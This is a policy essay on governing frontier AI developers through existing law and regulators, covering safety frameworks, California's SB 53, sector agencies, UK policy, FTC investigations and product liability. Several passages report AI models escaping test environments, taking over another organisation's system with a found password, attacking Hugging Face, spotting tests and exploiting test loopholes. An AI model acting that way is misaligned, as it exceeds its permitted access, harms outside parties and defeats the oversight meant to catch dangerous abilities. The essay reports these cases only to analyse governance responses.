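# Governing frontier AI developers through existing corporate, regulatory and risk-management institutions

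## The choice between borrowed and new institutions

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and work through long computer tasks with little supervision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. A government can govern these companies through institutions that already exist for other industries, such as consumer law or export controls, copy those institutions, or create new ones for AI. American states have been eager to write new law. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, almost 150 of which passed.

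Where the frontier begins depends partly on how it is defined. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses computing power and revenue. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A company that trains one is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous year. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), by a mostly Chinese group of companies and research institutes, defines the frontier by what models can do and sets no numerical threshold. A numerical threshold is easier to apply but goes out of date, so SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

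### Why governments worry

Misuse is the easiest risk to picture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, says that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in their operations. It is less clear whether AI would help a novice build a biological weapon. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule this out, but those tests did not show that the models would help.

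AI systems can also act against their operators' instructions. The same review found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

Models can also cause harm before release, because developers use them inside the company first. By August 2026, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, had pointed to recent incidents in which internally deployed models escaped the environments that developers built to test them. A law that takes effect only when a company sells something does not cover internal use. SB 53 regulates it lightly by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

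### What a safety framework contains

Developers have responded to these risks with safety frameworks, published documents that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Twelve companies had published a framework by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

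The core of the approach is an if-then rule. The company picks a threat, such as a biological attack, and describes the ability that would make a model dangerous. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold in this area if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The company then tests its models. If one reaches the threshold, OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Models that reach a further "Critical" threshold also need safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release them.

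METR sorts the contents of the companies' documents into nine elements. All twelve companies describe safeguards on release, some form of accountability and a way of updating the document. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Nine set capability thresholds, nine say when or how often they test, and nine say when they would hold back a release. Eight say when they would stop developing a model. Only seven commit to tests that try to bring out a model's full ability. This gap matters because almost any model will test below the threshold if the testers make little effort to bring out its abilities.

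A company can also rewrite its promises. Anthropic published one of the first frameworks, with a flat commitment not to train models beyond certain thresholds without proven safeguards. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) recounts that Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, citing competitive pressure. Under the new version, Anthropic would delay development only if it was in the lead and judged the risk of catastrophe significant.

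California's SB 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including thresholds, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, incident response and the risks of internal use. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Each company still chooses its own thresholds, so the state can punish a developer for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one.

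### Three forms of reuse

Direct application means an existing law or regulator governs AI developers without changes. For instance, a consumer-protection agency might investigate an AI company for misleading its customers, relying on the same statute it would use against a car dealer.

In internal adoption, an AI company copies a governance or risk-management practice from another industry, for example by setting up an audit department modeled on a bank's.

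In copied design, legislators model a new law or body on one from another field. The Cato Institute has suggested modeling frontier AI governance on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American brokerage industry funds to regulate itself.

### The law of the horse

Lawyers had a version of this argument about the internet thirty years ago. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a University of Chicago conference on the law of cyberspace that there was no such subject. *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996) compares it to "The Law of the Horse", a course that a former dean of the law school was proud the school did not offer. Many court cases involve horses, because people sell them, race them and get kicked by them. But Easterbrook argued that a student who read every case about kicks would still understand injury law badly, and would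 do better to learn the general rules of property, contract and injury and apply them to horses along with everything else.

His second reason was that lawyers' beliefs about computers were likely to be false, and he thought his own knowledge would be out of date in five years, if not five months. As he put it, "The blind are not good trailblazers." He therefore wanted legislators to get intellectual-property law right in general and then apply it to networks. He admitted that nobody knew whether the existing law was any good. American courts had not even settled when a researcher may photocopy a journal article. He was also open to some new arrangements, and wanted standards bodies to write menus of copying terms that computers could negotiate among themselves.

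In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) replied that old rules often depend on unstated features of the physical world. A shopkeeper can refuse to sell pornography to children because he can see that they are children. A website in the 1990s received only a request for a page, so the same statute, applied word for word, would fail online. Lessig identified four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and "architecture", meaning the physical world as people find it or build it. On the internet the architecture is code, and whoever writes the code decides much of what users can do. Governments can respond by changing the code. One of his examples was a browser that signals to websites that its user is a minor and hides everything else about them.

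The two men disagree less on the practical question than their papers' titles suggest. Lessig wanted lawyers to study the internet closely because it would expose the conditions that the old rules depended on, but he was not asking for a separate statute book for it. For example, law that begins at the point of sale depends on products not harming anyone outside the factory before they are sold, but an AI model with internet access can cause such harm while it is still in internal use.

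### What a transplanted institution needs

*On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law*, by the labour lawyer Otto Kahn-Freund (1974), considers what happens when one country copies another's law. Kahn-Freund compared moving a carburettor between cars, which only requires fitting it properly, with transplanting a kidney, which the new body may reject. Laws fall somewhere between the two. Rules on shipowners' liability are closer to the carburettor, but rules that depend on how a country divides political power among ministers, courts, unions and employers may be rejected, like the kidney.

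Kahn-Freund's main example was Britain's Industrial Relations Act of 1971. Part of the Act protected individual workers against unfair dismissal, using a diluted version of German law, and he thought that sort of rule fairly easy to transfer between countries. The provisions on unions and collective bargaining came mostly from the United States, where a collective agreement is generally a formal written document for a single plant. British bargaining was continuous and relied heavily on unwritten custom, so a rule that treated the agreement as a contract was hard to apply. The Act also asked a court to decide which union an employer must recognise, a choice that a regulatory commission makes in the United States. Kahn-Freund considered this a policy decision, for which a British government ought to answer to Parliament. Parliament repealed the Act later in 1974 but re-enacted the dismissal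 rules. This roughly matched what he expected, although the outcome also owed much to a change of government.

By contrast, Watson (1974) argued in *Legal Transplants*, published the same year, that societies borrow most of their laws from one another, so most law operates in a place very different from the one that produced it. Both views can be right, because borrowing can be common and still go wrong in the way Kahn-Freund described. Moving an institution between industries within one country is also a smaller change than the one Kahn-Freund had in mind, because the courts and the constitution stay the same. The missing conditions are likely to be more mundane. For example, FINRA works under the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency with its own powers over stockbrokers, and a copy of FINRA for AI would need some equivalent of the Commission.

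### The case for reuse and the case against it

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for proof, they leave people exposed to harm. Reusing existing institutions looks like a way around this. An existing agency has trained staff and can act without waiting for a new statute. Courts have already interpreted its powers, so companies know roughly what it can do, and decades of experience show what it does well and badly.

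New bodies, by contrast, are fragile. The US AI Safety Institute started with $10 million, and Wallsten writes that within eighteen months the government had "dismantled and repurposed" it under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Dismantled" overstates the change, since developers still work with the body on tests before release, but its mission did change with the administration. A larger budget does not guarantee stability. Britain's institute had £100 million, and it was also renamed and given a narrower scope.

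Direct application of an existing institution brings all of these advantages, but other forms of reuse bring only some. A company that adopts bank-style audit gets a tested method but no inspector. A new body copied from an existing one gets a design and a record to learn from, but it has to build its staff, budget and case law from nothing, as an invented body would.

The most common objection is that existing institutions are a poor fit for frontier AI. The textbook chapter *National Governance*, which draws on the political scientist Allan Dafoe, contrasts frontier AI with self-driving cars. Self-driving cars mainly endanger road users, and traffic-safety agencies already exist to deal with that danger. Frontier models pose risks in areas from national security to the economy, and no single agency covers them all. The chapter also finds that existing regulators have too little technical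 knowledge, coordinate too little with each other, and follow procedures that are slower than the technology. Wallsten adds that a user can turn a model from a harmless purpose to a harmful one during a conversation, which defeats controls that sort products into safe and dangerous. His objection applies to the development of frontier models. He thinks the tools, and often the laws, already exist for particular applications.

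A serious incident can fall through even a small gap in the rules. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* shows how much this duty depends on one definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages. It has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. Uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason.

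Borrowed institutions also keep their old weaknesses. Easterbrook's worry about copyright applies to any regulator that was underfunded, slow or too close to its industry before AI arrived.

The false reassurance that borrowed institutions can give is harder to spot. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries*, which otherwise favours borrowing, points out that most risk management developed to protect a particular company or person. If a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon, most of the harm falls on people who have no connection with the developer. A company could therefore run an excellent risk department and still leave the public exposed. Familiar names encourage false reassurance because a word like "audit" carries confidence that auditors earned in other fields. *AI is Like…* (Maas, 2023) reviews the many comparisons that people have drawn between AI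 and other things, and how those comparisons shape policy.

New institutions are not the solution. The World Internet Conference compared the preparedness of 24 countries, using public information up to the end of August 2026, and found most of them relatively strong on institutions and organisation but weaker on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. If these findings are right, many governments have enough offices but lack people who can test a model, and they will have to find those people whether they use existing institutions or create new ones.

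OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, reports early signs of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of AI. The company expects this to create "governance challenges that existing institutions are not equipped to address". If that happened, the case for reusing any existing institution would be weaker. OpenAI is well placed to see such signs, but it also has an interest in the remedy it proposes, which includes a federal law that would displace state rules on the same risks. It would still start with existing institutions. It wants Congress to build on the state laws and strengthen CAISI step by step, because founding a capable institution is hard.

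### Five tests

The arguments on both sides come down to five questions that one can put to any borrowed institution.

1. Does it reach the risk? A rule about released products can miss a model in internal use. A rule that protects customers can miss the victims of a cyberattack, who may never have bought anything from the developer.

2. Can it compel? Advice differs from an order to stop. OpenAI, for example, would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory before the release of the most capable models, but would give CAISI no power to block one.

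3. Has it the expertise? Someone on the staff has to be able to tell a searching test of a model from a superficial one. That depends on pay and computing power as well as on training.

4. Is it independent? The usual fear is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Politicians can bend an institution as well, and Wallsten notes that their influence is strongest at its creation, when the founders settle who appoints whom.

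5. Can it keep pace? An institution may keep up by revising its rules often, as California intends with its yearly review of definitions. It may also keep up by letting things through: under OpenAI's plan, if CAISI missed its deadline for an evaluation, the developer could release the model anyway.

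## Leaving AI to existing sector regulators

The simplest direct application is to leave AI to the agencies that already oversee aircraft, medicines, banks and workplaces. Jack Corrigan and Owen Daniels, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue for this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*. They see AI systems as tools and point out that regulators already oversee most of the places where people would use them.

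Corrigan and Daniels' most practical reason is speed. An agency can use its existing powers today, while a new AI agency would have to wait for a divided Congress to create it, then spend years hiring staff and becoming effective. They also think that knowledge of an industry is harder to acquire than knowledge of AI, so it makes more sense to teach aviation experts about AI than to teach AI experts about aviation, medicine, banking and other fields. Finally, Congress wrote many agencies' statutes broadly enough to cover technology that nobody anticipated.

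### Aircraft with AI on board

Their worked example is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation. By statute, the FAA must set minimum safety standards for aircraft, engines, propellers and "appliances", which covers the instruments and equipment used to fly a plane. This duty applies whether or not the equipment contains AI. The FAA could therefore set standards for an AI autopilot without new authority from Congress.

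*Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024) examines the powers of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in detail. It takes two uses of AI, air traffic control and onboard systems, identifies the offices responsible for each, and compares the legal powers with the risks. Two powers matter most for onboard systems. The FAA certifies aircraft, and nobody may legally fly one without its certificate. It also licenses pilots and approves their training, so it can require them to know how to handle a plane with AI on board. The paper concludes that the FAA probably needs no further powers over onboard systems.

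When the FAA checks software, it expects a program to give the same result every time and expects engineers to trace each function to a written requirement. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from training data, and the FAA's certification practices do not cover the quality of that data. The system may also respond differently in two situations that look identical to the pilot.

The agency did not appear to employ the experts needed to rewrite these procedures. When it lacked staff in the past, it delegated some certification work to outside parties. Watchdogs warned for years that it supervised those parties poorly, and such lapses contributed to recent safety incidents involving Boeing aircraft.

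Some FAA rules also assume that a human is flying. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, which generally favours applying existing law to AI, gives the example of the medical certificate that every required pilot must hold. Software cannot undergo a medical examination. The FAA can change such rules itself, but someone must first identify them.

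Aviation is close to the best case for leaving AI to existing sector regulators. The danger comes from the aircraft, one agency oversees aircraft, and manufacturers cannot sell many planes that aren't allowed to fly. Few uses of a general-purpose AI model have all three features.

### Powers that agencies have not used

A 2019 US executive order required federal agencies to review their powers over AI, and in 2020 the White House budget office issued guidance asking them to list the relevant statutes. Only the Department of Health and Human Services replied in detail.

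*Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, by Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues, makes more than 80 recommendations that agencies could carry out under existing law. The report, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress and the policy group Governing for Impact, covers the White House and its budget office, the labor and education departments, the housing regulators and nine financial bodies.

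*A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law* (Klarman and Conner, 2024) describes several ways the US government could use its current powers to regulate AI. The White House could require federal contractors, which employ roughly one-fifth of American workers, to meet conditions on AI, such as testing automated hiring systems before using them. Regulators could also make credit agencies disclose when AI helped to produce a credit score. More boldly, they could classify the largest cloud businesses, such as Google's and Amazon's, as essential infrastructure of the financial system. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in response to the 2008 financial crisis, would then put them under the Federal Reserve's supervision.

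Most of these ideas would regulate people who use AI, such as employers and lenders. A few come closer to regulating developers. For example, the government could plan to freeze assets or restrict transactions connected with AI technologies that contribute to a national emergency, but it would use that power after the emergency had begun. Klarman and Conner themselves say the measures are not sufficient.

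Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues also did not address whether each recommendation would survive a lawsuit. They published in June 2024, and by the end of that month the Supreme Court had made that question much more important.

### What Loper Bright changed

For forty years, American courts followed a rule from the 1984 case *Chevron*. If a statute was ambiguous, judges accepted any reasonable reading by the agency in charge of it, even if they would have chosen a different one. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still consider the agency's view and learn from its experience.

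Leaving AI to existing regulators depends on applying old statutes to new technology. Under *Chevron*, an agency that read its statute a little broadly could expect some deference from the courts. Now that *Chevron* has been overruled, an AI company can ask a judge to decide afresh what the statute means.

The ruling probably weakens some proposals more than others. The Court accepted that Congress sometimes deliberately leaves a decision to an agency, and Congress's instruction to the FAA to set the standards that safety requires looks like a clear case. The legal basis for the cloud proposal looks much weaker. Congress wrote that part of Dodd-Frank for organisations that transfer, clear or settle payments and trades between financial institutions, and a judge might well doubt that a cloud provider is one of them.

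Corrigan and Daniels think the ruling may even strengthen their case, because agencies that stick to existing powers need not spend scarce resources on new regulatory processes that companies could challenge. That is true of familiar procedures such as aircraft certification, but a company can also challenge a new AI rule that an agency makes under an old statute. The safest basis for such a rule is a law that mentions AI. Only Congress can pass one, and its slowness was the main reason for relying on old statutes.

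### Britain's five principles

Britain made this approach national policy in a March 2023 white paper. The Conservative government gave existing regulators five principles to apply to AI: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right. Each regulator would interpret the principles for its own field, using its existing powers. The government proposed no new statute or AI regulator, and at first it did not legally require regulators to consider the principles.

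The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, warned in 2023 that large parts of the economy, including recruitment, had no regulator able to apply the principles comprehensively. The next year, the House of Commons science committee said the £10 million that ministers had offered to prepare regulators for AI was clearly insufficient.

The UK's Labour government, which took office in July 2024, promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, Parliament has passed no such law. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) describes a framework that still consists of general legislation on subjects such as data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety.

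Britain does have the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with more than 100 technical specialists who test advanced models, but it is not a regulator and has no legal powers. The regulators that do have legal powers mostly lack its expertise. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, sets out the consequences. AISI sees new models before release only because the companies agree to show them. Nobody in government has a statutory right to that access, and nobody can order a developer to report an incident or stop a release that AISI considers unsafe. The report lists ten gaps, including weak controls on training and internal use.

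The voluntary access is also less secure than it sounds. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, an October statement to Parliament, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), described weeks of work with the companies and the American government to "retain" it. He confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A regulator with statutory powers would not normally have to negotiate for the right to inspect.

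By then ministers were reconsidering. A government spokesperson had said in September that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks.

On 19 October the government proposed an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents the amendment as a way to understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it much more broadly, as allowing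 the government to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refuse.

Yet on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a frontier AI law. In *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Reynolds also opposed legally requiring independent tests before release. His main worry was that Britain would lose access to the most advanced models, which come from abroad. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

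Research cited by Smith offers only weak evidence that a frontier AI law would cut off Britain's access to models. The Centre for the Governance of AI found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain its 7%. The EU does have one, along with many other rules that might deter developers, and its figure is only four percentage points higher. However, we can infer little from this research about how companies would react if a market much smaller than the EU made testing compulsory.

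### A cyberattack with no regulated product

Suppose a criminal signs up for a general-purpose model on the developer's own website and uses it to break into a hospital's computers. Which regulator is responsible, given that nobody has built the model into a medical device, an aircraft or a bank's lending system?

If a criminal used an AI model to hack a hospital in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration would have no aircraft to certify and the Food and Drug Administration would have no device to approve. The Department of Health and Human Services could ask whether the hospital had protected its patients' records, and prosecutors could charge the criminal. The Federal Trade Commission might investigate the developer if it had misled its customers or treated them unfairly. None of these agencies is responsible for checking, before a model is released, whether it is too good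 at hacking.

In Britain, the data-protection regulator could investigate the hospital and the police could pursue the criminal. AISI might well have known about the danger in advance. According to Constantin, it found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. AISI could tell the company and ministers but could not hold back the release.

The amendment to the cyber bill might help. Smith says that a model's developer could come under the law as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre used the model. But in the hospital case, the government's power over the developer could then depend on whether an unrelated power company happened to be a customer. The law might not cover a model that is still in internal use and has no customers.

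Corrigan and colleagues concede that some AI systems, including certain chatbots, "may not fall neatly under the jurisdiction of any particular agency", and they leave room for new powers over them. This concession is significant because being general-purpose is part of what makes a model a frontier model. Their argument works for AI in aircraft, but it offers little support for leaving the companies that train frontier models to sector regulators.

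Sector regulators can still do a lot to protect potential victims. A health regulator can make hospitals repair their systems, which helps regardless of which model an attacker uses. The British government has done some of this work on its own systems. Narayan reported that two pilot programmes used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments.

### Wheeler's case for a digital agency

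Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, thinks the existing agencies are too slow. In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, he argues that they and their statutes were designed for an industrial economy. The Federal Trade Commission's main statute, for example, dates from 1914. He adds that separate decisions by separate agencies do not amount to a national policy, even if each agency does well in its own sector.

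Wheeler wants a specialised federal agency with properly paid experts. The agency would identify and measure a risk, then bring in industry experts to help write a code of conduct, and punish companies that broke it. He wants to avoid the detailed, top-down rules that governments once wrote for utilities. Other proposals are stricter, such as the 2023 plan by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley for a body that would license developers.

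Good evidence supports his complaint about speed. In January 2018, General Motors asked the American road-safety agency to exempt a self-driving car from rules that assumed a human driver. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, the agency took 15 months just to ask for public comment, and it still had not decided when the company withdrew the request in 2020.

The FDA did better. Its approval process suited devices that stay the same, so a company that improved its diagnostic software might need a new review each time. Under guidance that the agency finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can describe in advance the changes it plans and how it will test them, then make them without a new submission. The FDA first suggested the idea in 2019, and Congress passed a short amendment in 2022 to confirm that the agency had the power. An existing regulator was able to adapt,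 but it took more than five years, while frontier developers release new models every few months.

The age of a statute proves less than Wheeler suggests. The Commission can apply the 1914 law to AI companies because it bans unfair methods of competition in very general words and because Congress extended it to unfair and deceptive practices in 1938. A new agency would also be slow, since Congress has not created one and Corrigan and colleagues are probably right that it would spend its first years hiring.

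Wheeler's proposed agency might also overlook a model that caused harm during internal testing, because he has in mind mainly companies that serve consumers. If companies help write the codes, the agency could become too close to the industry, as critics say the FAA has.

He is more convincing about responsibility. In the hospital example, a faster FDA would make no difference, because the FDA was never responsible for the model. Someone has to be responsible for the model itself. That need not mean taking aircraft regulation away from the FAA, and Corrigan and colleagues note that most of the major proposals combine existing regulators with some central body.

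## Consumer protection and liability law applied to AI companies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has authority over most American businesses, so it can investigate an AI developer even if the developer's technology is not used in a specially regulated product such as an aircraft or a medical device. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, whatever the company sells. Liability law is equally broad, since an injured person can sue almost any company. In 2026, regulators, states and private citizens used both consumer protection and liability law against frontier AI developers.

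### Deception and unfairness

LawAI's memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* sets out the tests for deceptive and unfair practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is deceptive if it involves a claim or omission that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning it affects what they choose. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before any consumer is harmed.

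Suppose a developer's safety framework promises not to release a model above a certain hacking threshold until safeguards are ready, and the developer then quietly releases one before they are. The claim was false, but a deception case would also depend on whether it was material, meaning likely to affect customers' decisions. The FTC presumes that a company's express claims are material, and a bank might well read the framework before connecting a model to its systems, though few people read one before using a chatbot for everyday tasks. Privacy policies are the nearest precedent. No general federal law required American websites to publish them, but the FTC could charge a company with deception if it promised to keep data secure and didn't.

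A policy change is much harder to challenge as deceptive when the company announces it. Anthropic publicly dropped its flat commitment on training in February 2026, and customers who signed up afterwards could read the new version. The FTC has pursued companies that applied weaker privacy terms to data they had collected under stronger ones, but an AI customer who dislikes a new framework can usually leave. Vague promises are also hard to break, especially when the company judges whether a risk is significant. Deception law therefore gives a developer's lawyers a reason to keep its framework vague.

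Under the unfairness test, a practice can be unfair even if the company made no promise about it. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) describes a possible case from Anthropic's IPO filing. Four of the company's models broke out of their test environments and reached real computer systems because an error had left internet access open. An early version of one model found a stored password, took control of another organisation's system and viewed one person's personal data.

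The owner of that system could not have avoided the intrusion. The benefits would also be little obstacle to an FTC case, because the agency would weigh those of the faulty test setup, not those of AI in general. The case is weakest on "substantial injury", since the known harm was small. It would probably not matter that the victim wasn't a customer. In 2021 the FTC banned the company behind SpyFone, an app for secretly monitoring phones, from the surveillance business, even though the people harmed were those the app tracked, not its customers.

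Misuse by criminals is a harder case. The LawAI memo cites a doctrine under which a company breaks section 5 by giving others the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. The FTC relied on it in 2024 against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. He later became chairman, and the FTC set the order aside in December 2025.

Section 5 generally carries no fine for a first violation, so the FTC negotiates an order and can fine the company for breaking it. In most of its data-security cases, companies agreed to adopt specific security practices and accept outside audits. In several, they had to delete models they had developed from illegally collected data. The LawAI memo suggests similar settlements for AI safety as a stopgap.

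An FTC order on AI safety would need technical detail. In 2018 an appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it required a "reasonable" security programme without specifying what the company had to do. An AI safety order would have to specify, for instance, how to contain a model during testing, so the FTC would need someone who knows how to do that.

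### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC began its investigation in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that it started before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models and code, and an FTC official said the attack made the matter more urgent.

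The investigation became public on 30 September. BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes an industry-wide inquiry into dangers to consumers that would include METR, which evaluates models but does not sell them. A week earlier, Ferguson had suggested that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests and the tests lead to real hacks. This is compatible with his dissent over Rytr, because in these tests the developer itself operates the agent.

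On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for evidence, similar to subpoenas. An FTC spokesperson confirmed them the next day. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Investigators could use those documents to build a deception case by comparing what a company told customers with what its engineers knew.

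The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. A spokesperson told Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that people at other AI companies had also received such demands, but did not name them. The FTC is using the demands to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit, and neither the documents nor the testimony request is an accusation.

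Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warned that its stance on AI safety could provoke "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Curi thinks the focus on Anthropic appears to confirm this warning. The evidence is thin, since OpenAI received the same kind of document demand. But Ferguson also co-chairs the president's new Super Intelligence Force, so the investigation has some connection to the White House.

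### The states go to court

State attorneys general have moved faster. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states filed coordinated suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the main charge as being that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. Texas has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's consumer-protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Many state statutes allow fines for a first violation, which gives these suits more force than an initial FTC case.

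Most of the alleged harms, such as encouragement of suicide, dangerous medical advice and the collection of children's data, come from ordinary use of a chatbot. Two parts of the complaints are closer to frontier risks. The states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, so a court may have to decide whether breaking a voluntary safety promise can mislead consumers. Iowa also makes a claim about the testing of autonomous agents. If that claim succeeds, consumer law would apply to conduct inside the company before release.

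### Is a chatbot a product?

A person who sues for negligence must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. In a strict product liability case, the claimant has to prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The defect may be a manufacturing flaw, a design flaw, or a failure to warn about a risk.

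American courts developed product liability rules for physical goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia published by the defendant. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product and that the publisher was not liable. Earlier courts had treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them as tools, like a compass. The *Winter* court suggested that faulty software might also count as a product.

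A chatbot resembles both. It is software that a company designs and tests, but the harm often comes from words, as with the mushroom book. Almazora reports that Anthropic told investors the law had not settled whether AI systems are products or services, and that the answer could affect how much the company owes.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under this theory, the company is responsible for features such as the model's tendency to agree with its users, regardless of the exact words the model produced.

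### Who caused the harm?

Even if a model is a defective product, a developer can argue that the user caused the harm. Courts traditionally treated suicide or a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, but many now ask whether the company could have foreseen it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, says it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. The claimant, whose husband died there, says ChatGPT helped plan the shooting.

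Safety policies and tests may make it harder for frontier developers to argue that they could not foresee a disaster. A company that publishes a threshold for biological weapons capabilities, tests each model against it and records the results has shown that it knew about the danger, and those records could help a claimant. A lawyer might therefore advise running fewer tests, but failing to test for a well-known danger could itself be negligent.

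### What the courts have decided

The most important ruling so far concerns Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. Megan Garcia sued it in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, though she said only that she was not prepared to decide at that early stage that the output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas the characters expressed. Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court tested her reasoning.

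In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI into one proceeding. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes eight of them, including five wrongful-death claims over people aged 16 to 48. The proceeding's name, which includes "product liability", does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

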